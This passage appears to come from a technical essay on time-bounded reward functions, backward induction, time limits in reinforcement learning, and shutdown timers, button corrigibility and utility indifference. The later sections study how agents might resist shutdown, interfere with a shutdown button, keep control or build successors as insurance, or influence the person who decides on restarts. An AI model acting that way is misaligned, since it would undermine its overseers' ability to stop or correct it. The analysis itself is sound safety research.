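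Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways to specify an objective over endless histories, and none is both the most expressive and easy to optimise. Reward machines and temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually", can each express some tasks that the other cannot. With a finite horizon and finitely many states and actions, a reward machine can in principle express any utility over histories, because it can have a separate state for every possible history. That would bring back the enormous numbers in the table above, so a reward machine is useful only when a few facts about the past are enough to determine the reward.

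An ordinary reward machine can count steps only by having a state for each count. In *About Time*, Roy, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) add clocks instead. A transition in their *timed reward machines* may have a *guard*, a condition on a clock's value such as "at most 14", and may *reset* a clock to zero. The agent also chooses how long to wait before each action. One of their examples is a taxi that must pick up a passenger before a deadline and gets more reward for driving slowly.

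Waiting can earn or lose reward, depending on the state. In another of their examples, two runs take the same three actions and spend the same total time waiting, but one waits in a worse place. With γ = 0.9 and whole-number clocks, the runs score about 6.4 and 5.1.

A timed reward machine can time a reward from an event by resetting a clock, which a list of per-step reward functions can't do. If the cook might put the pan on late, a designer who writes a list has to guess when the soup will be ready. The machine can reset its clock when the pan goes on and give the reward of 5 three steps later.

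With whole-number clocks, Roy and colleagues add the readings to the state, as we added t to the room. If 14 is the largest number in any guard, all readings above 14 satisfy the same guards, so a single value can represent them all. The *end* state likewise represents every clock reading from τ onwards.

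## Computing and learning the best behaviour

Once a designer has chosen the reward functions, the next problem is to work out what the robot should do at each step. If the effects of its actions on the state are known, a short calculation gives the exact answer. Otherwise the robot has to learn from experience, which can go wrong if it has no way to track the current step.

### The Bellman equation with a clock

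Let Q(t, s, a) be the best expected score from step t onwards for a robot that is in state s at step t and takes action a. Then

Q(t, s, a) = R(t)(s, a) + E[max Q(t + 1, s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next action a′, and E averages over the possible next states. In words, the best score is the reward for this step plus the best score from wherever the robot ends up. Nothing counts from the horizon onwards, so Q(τ, s, a) = 0 for every state and action. This is the finite-horizon *Bellman equation*.

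The equation for the discounted default has no clock:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)].

Here the same unknown function appears on both sides of the equation, so we have to find a Q that satisfies it. With a fixed horizon, Q at step t depends only on Q at step t + 1, and we already know Q at step τ.

The usual way to solve the equation without a clock is *value iteration*. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) describes it as solving the problem for a horizon of one step, then two steps, and so on, until the answer is close enough. The number of rounds depends on γ. In one family of problems from the paper, finding the best policy takes time proportional to 1/(1 − γ) × log(1/(1 − γ)), so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.999 makes the calculation about 300 times as long. With a fixed horizon, the calculation takes exactly τ rounds and doesn't need to converge.

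### Backward induction

*Backward induction* computes the best action at the last step first, then at each earlier step in turn. Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and let V(t, s) be the best expected score from state s at step t.

1. Set V(τ, s) = 0 for every state s.
2. Start with t = τ − 1. For every state and action, compute Q(t, s, a) = R(t)(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(t + 1, s′), summed over the next states s′.
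3. For every state, let V(t, s) be the largest of the values Q(t, s, a), and record an action that achieves it.
4. Reduce t by one and repeat steps 2 and 3, stopping after t = 0.

The recorded actions form a *clock-dependent policy*, which may assign different actions to the same state at different steps. If two actions tie, either will do.

The values for step τ are correct because they are all zero. Now suppose the values for step t + 1 are correct. By the splitting law, the score from step t is the reward at step t plus the score from step t + 1. Whatever the robot does first, it can't expect more than V(t + 1, s′) afterwards, and it can get exactly that by following the recorded actions. So the values for step t are correct too.

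The calculation fills in τ × |S| × |A| values of Q, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Each value needs at most |S| multiplications, so the running time is proportional to τ|S|²|A|, or to τ|S||A| if every action has only one possible result. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the calculation takes at most 8,000 multiplications. Trying every sequence of actions from one starting state would mean checking about 1.1 trillion sequences. A general-purpose solver that ran 20 rounds of value iteration on the clock-augmented states, using the full transition table, would need over 3.2 million multiplications to get the same answer.

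The running time of backward induction is proportional to the horizon τ, so it grows exponentially with the number of binary digits in τ. A horizon of one million takes only 20 binary digits to write but requires a million rounds, and each extra digit doubles the number of rounds. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018) prove in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* that finding an optimal policy is EXPTIME-complete when the input gives the horizon in binary, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this problem.

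The result of Balaji and colleagues doesn't affect a time-bounded utility function whose list of reward functions is written out in full. A list of a million reward functions is already a very long input, and the work grows only polynomially with the input's length. The result applies again if the designer abbreviates the list to "use this reward function a million times".

### The two rooms, worked backwards

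In the two-room example, the robot earns 1 for each step it stays in the Hall and 5 for staying in the Kitchen at step 3. Each sum below is the immediate reward plus the best score from the next step. The table starts with the last step, so it can be read from top to bottom.

| Step | Hall, stay | Hall, move | Best in the Hall | Kitchen, stay | Kitchen, move | Best in the Kitchen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
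| 3 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | stay, 1 | 5 + 0 = 5 | 0 + 0 = 0 | stay, 5 |
| 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 5 = 5 | move, 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0 + 1 = 1 | stay, 5 |
| 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 | stay, 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 | either, 5 |
| 0 | 1 + 6 = 7 | 0 + 5 = 5 | stay, 7 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0 + 6 = 6 | move, 6 |

From the Hall, the values at steps 0 to 3 are 7, 6, 5 and 1. From the Kitchen, they are 6, 5, 5 and 5. A robot that starts in the Hall should stay, stay, move and stay, for a total of 7. One that starts in the Kitchen has time to go to the Hall, watch the door for a step and come back, for a total of 6.

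The table also covers situations that the best plan never reaches. If someone carries the robot into the Kitchen just before step 1, the entry for that room and step still gives the right action. Each row gives the best score for a late start. For example, a robot switched on in the Hall at t0 = 2 can earn at most 5.

### What the clock is worth

The best action in the Hall depends on the clock, so a robot that can see only the room can't score as high as one that can also see the clock. If it also chooses without randomness, it has four possible policies. Starting in the Hall, the two policies that stay there score 4, the one that moves to the Kitchen and stays there scores 5, and the one that moves at every step scores 0. The best of the four therefore scores 2 less than the clock-dependent policy.

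Acting randomly recovers a little of the loss. Suppose the robot stays in the Hall with probability p at each step, and always stays in the Kitchen once it gets there. It earns p + p² + p³ + p⁴ on average for watching the door. It misses the soup only if it stays in the Hall at steps 0, 1 and 2, so the soup adds 5(1 − p³) on average. The total peaks at about 5.33, when p ≈ 0.42.

Earlier we saw that a random choice can never be the only optimal one. That argument assumes the robot can choose separately at each step. A robot without a clock has to use the same rule at all four steps, and tossing a coin is a crude way for it to do different things at different times.

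### Steps elapsed and steps left

The clock counts up from step 0, but some work counts down instead. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, defines a *runtime-limited agent*, which takes exactly n actions and collects n rewards. Its best value satisfies

V[0](s) = 0 and V[n + 1](s) = max Σ P(s′ | s, a)(R(s, s′) + γV[n](s′)),

where the maximum is over actions and the sum is over next states. The number in square brackets is the number of steps left, so n = τ − t. The reward function is the same at every step.

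Holtman uses these agents in proofs about a system that lets people replace an agent's reward function while the agent is running. The proofs show that a property holds for an agent with no steps left, and that if it holds with n steps left, it also holds with n + 1. Letting n grow without limit then proves the same property for an ordinary discounted agent.

If τ never changes, a robot can use either count, since each determines the other. The choice matters when the length of the run varies.

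- If the rewards and the rules for what happens next are the same at every step, a countdown is enough. An agent with three steps left faces the same problem in a run of 4 steps as in a run of 400, so one table covers both. This remains true with a constant discount factor.
- If the rewards depend on the number of steps left, such as a bonus for being in the Hall at the end, a countdown is also enough.
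- If some rewards depend on the steps elapsed, the robot needs both counts. The soup is ready at step 3 however long the run is. With one step left, staying in the Kitchen is worth 5 if τ = 4 and nothing if τ = 3.

The elapsed count alone is also not enough in the last case, because at step 2 in the Hall the robot should move if τ = 4 and stay if τ = 3.

Holtman's paper also includes a learning agent that uses the same equations but starts again from n before every action. It therefore has a sliding horizon and the delay problems described earlier. In a runtime-limited agent, n falls by one after each action until it reaches zero.

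### Learning under a hidden time limit

A robot that doesn't know the transition probabilities can estimate Q from experience. In *Q-learning*, it keeps a table of estimates and adjusts one after each step. If it takes action a in state s at step t, receives a reward r and arrives in s′, it moves its estimate of Q(t, s, a) towards r + max Q(t + 1, s′, a′). At the last step, it moves the estimate towards r alone. Using one estimate to improve another is called *bootstrapping*.

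If the table has no column for time, the robot learns from two kinds of target in the same state. The target usually includes the estimated value of the next state, but not when time has just run out. The estimate settles somewhere between the two, at a value that isn't correct for any particular step. The mix of targets also depends on the robot's behaviour. If the robot always stays in its starting state for T steps, the episode seems to end from there with probability 1/T at each step, but if it always leaves at once and T is greater than 1, the episode never does.

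Control theorists had long included time in such problems, and Harada had done so for reinforcement learning in 1997. But Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues observed in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that the field had largely overlooked the point. In one of their several small examples, an agent can wait for no reward or jump into a trap, which gives a reward of 1 for the jump and then -1 at every remaining step. The agent should wait until the last step and then jump. They argue that if it can't observe the time, it can do no better than always wait and score 0. This is correct for three or more steps, but with exactly two, jumping with probability one half at each step gives an average score of 0.25.

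Another example is a grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move costs 1, staying put is free, and an episode lasts three steps. The agent starts in a random cell. With a separate table for each step, Q-learning finds the best policy. The agent goes to the nearest goal if there is time and stays put otherwise. Without separate tables, the agent always sets off for the nearest goal, even when it can't get there in time.

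The formula that Pardo and colleagues derive explains why. A cell next to the larger goal gets the correct value of 49. Further away, the agent bootstraps two times in three, so with their discount factor of 0.99 each cell is worth −1 + 0.66 times its best neighbour. This gives about 31.3 at two moves from the goal, 19.7 at three and 12.0 at four. The last figure should be 0, because the agent has only three steps and can't reach the goal from there. The best policy here doesn't depend on the time, but the agent still needs to know the time during training to learn that policy. Methods that learn only from complete episodes avoid the false values, though they can't solve the jumping problem without a clock either.

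In a third example, a driver in a slow queue must reach an exit nine places ahead. Staying in the queue advances the car one place with probability 0.5. Overtaking does so with probability 0.8, but causes a crash with probability 0.1. If the car is one place from the exit with one step left, the driver should overtake. With two steps left, the driver should stay in the queue first and overtake only if the car hasn't advanced. This plan succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, whereas overtaking immediately, and again if the car neither advances nor crashes, succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. Agents that observed the remaining time learned to adapt in this way, while those that didn't learned various worse policies.

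Pardo and colleagues then ran a larger test on 19 simulated movement tasks, with ten training runs for each. They used PPO, a standard learning algorithm that trains a neural network, and gave one version the remaining time as an extra input. The time limit was 1,000 steps in all but one task, where it was 50. The version with the time input learned clearly better on several tasks. With γ = 0.99, the two versions often did equally well at first, but then the one without the time input stopped improving. As it got better at staying upright, it reached the time limit more often, so its training targets conflicted more. With γ = 1, the performance of the version without the time input often collapsed.

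The clock also changed how the agents moved. One task rewarded a one-legged robot for travelling forward in episodes of 300 steps. The agent with the clock learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. It would have fallen over afterwards, but anything after the last step did not affect its reward. The agent without the clock sometimes learned to stand still and collect the small reward for staying upright.

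These tests are old, and they don't mean that an agent without a clock always does badly. Pardo and colleagues point out that it may do well if it rarely reaches the time limit or if γ is small. It may also be able to work out the time from its observations, such as the distance it has travelled, or count the steps if it has a memory. When the start is fixed and nothing is random, an agent can choose its actions from the time alone. For example, a robot that starts in the Hall can follow "stay, stay, move, stay" without looking at which room it is in.

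### Deadlines and interruptions

Sometimes a time limit is only a convenience in training. An engineer may want a robot to walk indefinitely but restart it every few minutes so that it practises from many positions. When a restart interrupts the robot, the learner should still include the estimated value of the state the robot had reached. Pardo and colleagues call this *partial-episode bootstrapping*. After training in episodes of 200 steps, their one-legged robot could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

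Partial-episode bootstrapping also helped agents that learn from stored experience. On a grid task with a limit of 200 steps, storing more experience made learning much worse when the agent treated interruptions as real endings. With partial-episode bootstrapping, the amount stored made almost no difference on average over 30 runs.

Current software makes the distinction explicit. Gymnasium, a widely used library of training environments, has one signal for *termination*, when the task ends, and another for *truncation*, when something outside the task stops the episode. Gymnasium can also add the time to the agent's observations. Pardo and colleagues recommend Tonic, a library whose agents support time-awareness and partial-episode bootstrapping.

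For a time-bounded utility function, reaching step τ is termination, but this is easy to get wrong because Gymnasium's standard time limit signals truncation. In the two-room example, a learner that bootstraps at step 4 will add its estimate of V(4, Kitchen) to the reward of 5 for the soup. This is harmless in a table that starts with zeros, because the entry for step 4 never changes, but a neural network may extrapolate from earlier steps and add about another 5.

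Terminations and truncations can occur in the same training run. If τ = 1,000 and the engineer restarts the robot after every 200 steps, only an ending at step 1,000 is a termination. The other restarts are truncations, and the learner should bootstrap from the value at the next clock reading. Some episodes also need to start at a later clock reading, or the robot will never practise the last 800 steps.

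### Discounting by the clock

A recent application replaces the constant discount factor with a general sequence of weights d_0, d_1, d_2 and so on, which start at 1 and never increase. In a list of reward functions, this means R(t)(s, a) = d_t r(s, a) for a single reward function r. If we divide the Bellman equation by d_t and write q(t, s, a) for Q(t, s, a)/d_t, we get

q(t, s, a) = r(s, a) + (d_{t+1}/d_t) E[max q(t + 1, s′, a′)].

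Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) use this form in *Decoupling Time and Risk*. The ratio d_{t+1}/d_t is always γ with exponential discounting, but with hyperbolic weights d_t = 1/(1 + 0.05t) it rises from about 0.952 at step 0 to 0.992 at step 100, so the agent becomes more patient as the episode goes on. The agent is still time-consistent because t is always counted from the start of the episode. Fedus and colleagues (2019) instead restarted the weights from d_0 at every step and learned a policy that did not depend on the step number.

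Moghimi and colleagues compared the two approaches on 50 Atari video games, with three training runs per game. The time-consistent agent did better on 39 games, with a mean improvement of 39.89 per cent and a median of 18.14 per cent. Some of this improvement came from being given the time. When the other agent was also given the time but kept its inconsistent weights, the time-consistent agent did better on 33 games, and the mean and median improvements fell to 15.73 and 8.02 per cent.

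The second comparison is more informative, though I'm not sure that consistency explains all of the remaining gap. The time-consistent agent is also more patient late in a game, which helps if late points count in full. Training ran for 40 million frames instead of the usual 200 million, and the experiment left out five especially difficult games. It also didn't include a comparison with ordinary exponential discounting, so it doesn't show that hyperbolic weights are a good choice for these games.

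The framework also covers agents that care about risk. Suppose an investor judges a plan by the average of its worst tenth of outcomes. The best action may then depend on how much the investor has already earned, so the state must include the running total of earnings as well as the time. Moghimi and colleagues prove that backward induction still works on this larger state when the horizon is finite and known. Their proof requires that if one set of outcomes is at least as good as another in every state, it is also at least as good when the state is random.

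In one experiment, an investor could pay 100 halfway through for a goal worth 1,000, pay 150 at the end for a goal worth 2,000, or do both if they had enough money. These are the results over 30 periods.

| Investor | Chance of buying the early goal | Chance of buying the late goal | Average total utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk-neutral, no discounting | 0.228 | 0.737 | 1,702 |
| Risk-neutral, hyperbolic discounting | 0.438 | 0.587 | 1,612 |
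| Risk-averse, no discounting | 0.889 | 0.062 | 1,014 |
| Risk-averse, hyperbolic discounting | 0.842 | 0.087 | 1,015 |

Hyperbolic discounting made the risk-neutral investor much more likely to buy the early goal. The risk-averse investor nearly always bought it even without discounting, so discounting made little difference.

### The statistical price of a clock

A separate table for each step has more entries to learn, and each entry gets less data. Researchers measure the cost by *regret*, the total reward that a learner loses, compared with the best policy, while it is still learning. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) gives lower bounds on regret that hold for any learning algorithm in the worst case. Over K episodes of τ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, the bounds are, up to a constant factor,

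- √(τ²|S||A|K) if the transition probabilities are the same at every step, and
- √(τ³|S||A|K) if they may differ from step to step.

Letting the transition probabilities depend on the step therefore multiplies the bound by √τ, which is 10 for a horizon of 100 steps. It multiplies the number of episodes needed to find a nearly optimal policy by τ, or 100. These factors arise because the learner has to estimate τ separate sets of transition probabilities, and its observations at one step give no information about the others. The proofs use environments whose states form a tree, and the depth of the tree can be at most a third of the horizon.

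An agent needs to estimate transition probabilities separately for each step if the dynamics change over time, but not if only the rewards change. In the two-room example, the reward function changes at step 3, but the door works the same way throughout. If the robot crosses from the Kitchen to the Hall at step 0, it learns what the same action would do at steps 1, 2 and 3. It can pool its observations from every step to estimate one set of transition probabilities, then use backward induction with the designer's list of reward functions. If the cook sometimes locked the door at step 2, crossings at step 0 would no longer reliably show what happens at step 2.

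If the robot also has to discover the rewards, a separate reward function for each step gives it more to learn. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, it has 800 average rewards to estimate instead of 40. By a rough estimate, this should still add less regret than dynamics that change from step to step. Learning the rewards at one step adds regret of about √(|S||A|K), so learning them at all τ steps adds about τ√(|S||A|K), which is the same order as the bound for unchanging dynamics.

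Ordinary Q-learning with a clock can need more observations than necessary, because it uses each one to adjust the estimate for a single step, even if the dynamics never change. If they never change and the robot knows the list of reward functions, it can use one observed move from s to s′ under action a to adjust Q(t, s, a) for every t, each time using the reward R(t)(s, a) and its estimate for step t + 1. In the two-room example, one crossing then updates four entries.

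## Joining two tasks in sequence and ending with a shutdown timer

A robot usually has more than one job to do. Because a time-bounded utility function includes its own horizon, a designer can join two of them end to end, using the same symbol as for histories:

(τ1, R1) ▷ (τ2, R2) = (τ1 + τ2, R), where

- R(t) = R1(t) if t < τ1, and
- R(t) = R2(t − τ1) if τ1 ≤ t < τ1 + τ2.

The joined function's horizon is the sum of the two tasks' horizons. From step τ1 onwards, subtracting τ1 from the step number restarts the count, so the later task's reward functions apply in their original order. The joined function's list of reward functions is R1 followed by R2.

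The *soup task* is the four-step example with the two rooms. In the *Hall task*, a visitor arrives just after the soup task ends, and the robot earns 10 for being in the Hall at that step, whatever action it takes. The Hall task has a horizon of 1, so the soup task followed by the Hall task has a horizon of 5. The last reward function of the combined task is R(4) = R2(4 − 4) = R2(0).

If h1 lasts exactly τ1 steps, then by the splitting law the total score of h1 ▷ h2 is U1(0, h1) + U2(0, h2), where U1 and U2 are the scores under the separate tasks. A robot that starts at t0 = 2 has two steps of the soup task left, and the Hall task still starts at step 4.

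### Grouping and order

Joining tasks in sequence is *associative*, meaning that with three tasks F1, F2 and F3, the result is the same whichever neighbours the designer joins first. Both (F1 ▷ F2) ▷ F3 and F1 ▷ (F2 ▷ F3) have the horizon τ1 + τ2 + τ3. Both use R1(t) before step τ1 and R2(t − τ1) for the next τ2 steps. After that, both use R3(t − τ1 − τ2), because subtracting τ1 + τ2 at once gives the same result as subtracting τ1 and then τ2.

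The empty function (0, ∅) is neutral, because joining an empty list to another list, before or after it, changes nothing.

A *monoid* is a collection with an associative way of combining its members and a neutral member. The natural numbers form a monoid under addition, with 0 as the neutral member, and so do strings of text under joining, where the neutral member is the empty string. A program can therefore start from the empty function and append tasks one at a time, or prepare blocks of tasks separately and join them later, with the same result. It can't remove a task by joining another to it, because joining never shortens the horizon.

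The order of the tasks matters. If the Hall task comes first, a robot that starts in the Hall earns 10 immediately, stays there, and then earns 7 from the soup task, for a total of 17. If the soup task comes first, the best total is 14.

### How a later task changes an earlier one

A robot that starts in the Hall can earn 7 from the soup task on its own, but the plan that earns 7 ends in the Kitchen, so the robot then gets nothing from the Hall task. If it stays in the Hall throughout, it earns only 4 from the soup task but 10 from the Hall task. This total of 14 makes staying in the Hall the best plan for the joined function.

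When the soup task stands alone, backward induction starts with a value of 0 for both rooms at step 4. In the joined function, it starts with 10 for the Hall and 0 for the Kitchen, so the Hall task works like a terminal reward. Any bonus above 3 would change the plan, because the robot loses 3 in the soup task by staying put.

A designer can avoid the conflict here by putting a one-step gap between the tasks, with a function that gives 0 to everything. The robot then takes the pan off the heat at step 3, crosses to the Hall at step 4, and collects the 10 at step 5, for a total of 17, compared with the 14 it would still earn by staying in the Hall. The gap works because the robot needs only one step to get back. It wouldn't help if the soup task used up something the next task needed, such as the robot's only clean cloth.

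More generally, adding a later task doesn't change the best behaviour in an earlier one if the later task's best score is the same from every state in which the earlier task can end. Otherwise, the robot may have a reason to prepare for the later task during the earlier one.

### Cancelling the preparation

Preparing for the later task can defeat the purpose of the earlier one. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe a robot at a concert venue. It first gives wristbands at the entrance to guests it judges to be 18 or over, then serves drinks at the bar. Half the guests are adults, and a guest's appearance matches their true age group two-thirds of the time.

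At the entrance, the robot loses 1 if it asks for identification. People also check one guest in a hundred, and the robot loses 1 if they find a mistake. At the bar, it earns 1 for serving a guest with a wristband and loses 1 for serving one without. If only the entrance reward counted, the robot would give wristbands to the guests who look old enough. When both rewards count, it gives every guest a wristband, which raises its expected total per guest from about 0.50 to 0.99.

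Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is *seamless transition*. The agent pursues a reward R until a set time and a reward R′ afterwards, and at the switch it receives a one-off correction of

V*(R) − V(R′).

V*(R) is the best expected score under the old reward, and V(R′) is the score the agent expects under the new one. The correction compensates the agent for any loss from the change and removes any gain. An agent given this correction provably acts optimally for R before the switch and for R′ after it.

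In the two-room example, the robot keeps the rewards it has already earned, so the correction needs to cover only future rewards. The soup task gives no reward after step 3, so the correction at step 4 is 0 − 10 = −10 in the Hall and 0 in the Kitchen. With the correction, staying in the Hall earns 4 − 10 + 10 = 4, while going for the soup earns 7. The robot therefore takes the pan off the heat and then gets nothing from the Hall task. This is an improvement only if the designer doesn't want the robot to prepare for the Hall task. If the 10 is the true value of greeting the visitor, staying in the Hall, which was worth 14 before the correction, was the better plan.

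A reader suggested that time-bounded functions were the same technique, and Dalrymple replied that they solve a different and technically easier problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke's agent must act before the switch as if its old reward would continue, but an agent with a time-bounded function needn't act as if it had more time than it does.

Suppose a robot earns 1 per step for watching a door. It could instead spend the first four steps installing a second camera, earning nothing in that time but doubling its reward afterward. Over 20 steps, watching earns 20 and installing the camera earns 16 × 2 = 32. If the old reward would have lasted 20 steps but a seamless transition comes at step 4, the robot still spends all four steps installing the camera, because the correction credits it with the reward it would have earned in the later steps. With a time-bounded function and τ = 4, it watches the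 door and earns 4. The camera is harmless, but the same reasoning could lead an agent to gather money or influence for later steps under the old reward that will never happen.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn that the correction is unstable, because an agent would expect neither to gain nor to lose by deleting it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than all of V(R′). If the robot subtracted 99 per cent, staying in the Hall would earn 4.1, still well below 7. A joined time-bounded function is an ordinary sum of rewards on a fixed schedule, so it is time-consistent and has no correction to delete.

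### Building the timer

Sometimes a designer wants the later task to affect the earlier one. Dalrymple's *shutdown timer* is a task followed by a penalty for not having shut down. Let every reward in the task lie between m and M, with m less than M. Two runs of the task can then differ by at most D = τ1(M − m). The designer selects a number C greater than 1 and joins the task to a second function with

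- R2(t)(s, a) = 0 if s is a shutdown state, and
- R2(t)(s, a) = −C × D otherwise.

The second horizon τ2 can be any positive whole number. If τ1 = 10, rewards are between 0 and 1, and C = 20, then D is 10 and the penalty is 200.

If some policy guarantees that the agent shuts down by step τ1, then an optimal agent shuts down by then with probability at least 1 − 1/C. With C = 20, the bound is 95 per cent.

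1. The policy that is certain to shut down in time pays no penalty. Each step of the task earns at least m, so its expected score is at least τ1 × m.
2. Let p be the probability that some other policy shuts down in time. It earns at most τ1 × M from the task, and its expected penalty is at least (1 − p) × C × D.
3. If p is less than 1 − 1/C, then (1 − p) × C is greater than 1, so the expected penalty is greater than D. The expected score is therefore less than τ1 × M − D, which equals τ1 × m. The policy that is certain to shut down does better, so this one isn't optimal.

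In the example, a policy with a 90 per cent chance of shutting down on time can score at most 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −10 on average, while a policy that is certain to shut down on time scores at least 0. At 95 per cent, the upper limit is 10 − 0.05 × 200 = 0, so the two policies could tie.

An agent would accept a 5 per cent chance of failure only if its whole reward of 10 depended on taking that risk. Each extra percentage point of risk lowers its expected utility by 2, so it would accept at most half a percentage point to gain a reward of 1. If every action has only one possible outcome, a fixed plan either shuts the agent down in time or doesn't, and if C is above 1, every optimal plan shuts it down in time.

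The agent must already be off at time τ1, which matters if switching off takes a step. Suppose the robot in the soup task can switch itself off in either room, and being off earns 0. The rewards lie between 0 and 5, so D is 20, and with C = 20 the penalty is 400. To be off at step 4, the robot has to switch off at step 3, when the soup is ready. Its best plan is to watch the door for three steps and then switch off, which earns a total of 3.

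A one-step gap fixes this too. The robot takes the pan off the heat at step 3, switches off at step 4, and is off when the penalty would apply at step 5, so it earns the full 7. The gap adds no rewards, so two runs still differ by at most 20 before the penalty, and a penalty of 400 still gives the 95 per cent bound.

The length of the penalty phase matters if the robot misses its deadline. With τ2 = 1, the robot is penalized once and then has no further reason to switch off, because nothing later counts. With τ2 = 5, every extra step adds a penalty of 400, so switching off late is still worthwhile until the last of those steps, when the robot can no longer be off in time to avoid a penalty.

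The timer depends on the robot preparing for the penalty while it still has work to do. A seamless transition would remove that incentive, because if the robot were still on at the transition, the correction would compensate it for the penalty it expected.

### When shutdown can fail

A real off switch may stick. Let q be the highest probability of timely shutdown that any policy can achieve, and let the penalty phase last one step. The policy that achieves q has an expected score of at least τ1 × m − (1 − q) × C × D. An optimal policy with shutdown probability p must do at least as well, but it scores at most τ1 × M − (1 − p) × C × D. Therefore

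τ1 × M − (1 − p) × C × D ≥ τ1 × m − (1 − q) × C × D.

Rearranging gives D ≥ (q − p) × C × D, and so p ≥ q − 1/C. With q = 0.99 and C = 20, an optimal agent shuts down in time with probability at least 94 per cent. This is the original bound when q is 1. If q is below 1/C, the bound is negative, so it provides no guarantee.

This result doesn't extend to longer penalty phases. Suppose the phase lasts ten steps and the robot has two switches. The first turns the robot off in time with probability 0.9, but otherwise jams and leaves it on for all ten steps. The second turns it off in time with probability 0.5, and otherwise one step late. The expected number of penalties is 1 with the first switch and 0.5 with the second, so the robot uses the second, even though that makes the robot much less likely to be off in time.

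A reader of Dalrymple's post objected that an agent unsure whether it would really shut down might take precautions. It could keep some control over the world after its supposed shutdown, or build another machine to switch it off if its own attempt failed. The definition of shutdown would then have to exclude every such precaution, while the agent searched for one that the definition missed.

Dalrymple answered that the proof assumes a policy that is certain to shut the agent down, which makes insurance unnecessary. The proof might need the stronger assumption that the agent can always combine an action's outside effects with shutting down. The reader doubted that an agent would ever be completely certain about a physical event. Dalrymple suggested that even with a small failure probability ε, the insurance wouldn't justify building a successor, as long as the designer kept 1 − 1/C at or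 below 1 − ε.

That condition seems too weak. Perfect insurance would save the agent ε × C × D on average. At the limit of Dalrymple's condition, where ε = 1/C, this equals D, the entire range of the task's total reward. The table uses τ1 = 10 and rewards between 0 and 1, so D = 10.

| Chance that the best attempt fails, ε | C | Lower bound on timely shutdown | Value of perfect insurance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
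| 0.05 | 20 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 0.949 | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.998 | 10 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.01 |

A larger C improves the bound but also makes insurance more valuable. To keep the value of insurance below 1 per cent of the task's range, C must be less than 0.01/ε. If the switch fails one time in a thousand, C must be below 10, which limits the bound to just under 90 per cent.

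The reader also pointed out that an agent may give up very little by working on insurance. If it finishes its task with half a day left, it has no other use for the time, so a maximiser will work on insurance for any gain at all, which is a real weakness. Dalrymple agreed that it might help to combine the timer with *satisficing*, where an agent stops once its result is good enough, and suggested making the agent use as little energy as possible after reaching the maximum score.

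### Timers and shutdown buttons

With a timer, the people using the machine no longer decide when it stops. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies the harder case of a button that people may or may not press. The agent acts once, observes whether someone has pressed the button, and acts again. It has a normal utility function if nobody presses it and a shutdown utility function if somebody does.

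They want the agent to do its normal work until someone presses the button, then shut down, without trying to prevent or cause the press. Any agents it builds should obey the button too. Arbital's *Utility indifference* adds that an agent that can modify itself should want to keep the switch working.

The difficulty is deciding how much to reward the agent for shutting down. Suppose normal work earns a reward of 10 and there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press the button. The agent can lower that chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent, but doing either reduces its reward for normal work from 10 to 9. These are its expected scores.

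| Payoff for shutting down after a press | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

With a payoff of 0, the agent interferes to stay on, and with a payoff of 20 it interferes to get itself shut down. Soares and colleagues prove in general that a payoff set too low or too high has these effects. In the example, the agent leaves the button alone if the payoff is between 7.75 and 10.25. If interfering reduces the agent's utility by only 0.01, that range shrinks to between about 9.98 and 10.003.

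One response is *utility indifference*, which adjusts the payoff so that the agent expects the same score whether or not someone presses the button. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) object in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that the agent would then act as if shutdown were impossible and would have no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down safely.

The timer avoids this balancing problem. The change from the task to the penalty always comes at step τ1, so the agent can't make it more or less likely. The designer doesn't need to find an exact value of C, since any value above 1 gives some guarantee if it is possible to shut down with certainty.

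But if someone notices at step 2 that the robot is about to flood the Kitchen, a timer that shuts it down at step 10 won't help, and the robot may even have a reason to resist being shut down sooner. Dalrymple accepted a reader's point that the timer is hardly a form of *corrigibility*, meaning willingness to accept correction, because nobody has any input after the agent starts.

Thornley and colleagues think that a timer would help, but that it may be impossible to find a duration long enough for the agent to be capable and short enough for it to be safe. A designer can partly avoid this problem by dividing a long job into short runs, each with its own timer. A person then decides after each run whether to start the next, which gives people some control, but only between runs.

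The runs then need separate utility functions. If the designer joins them with ▷, the robot has a reason to prepare for the second run during the first, perhaps by influencing the person who decides whether to restart it. Training can create the same incentive. When readers discussed a similar scheme, Dalrymple said the pause must prevent the results of later runs from affecting what the agent learns about whether to pause.

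### Agents with no preference about length

A different approach is to train an agent to have no preference about how long it runs. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST, where a trajectory is a history that ends in shutdown. The agent may prefer one five-step trajectory to another, but it has no preference between a five-step trajectory and a two-step one. Preference is defined only by behaviour. An agent prefers an option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random.

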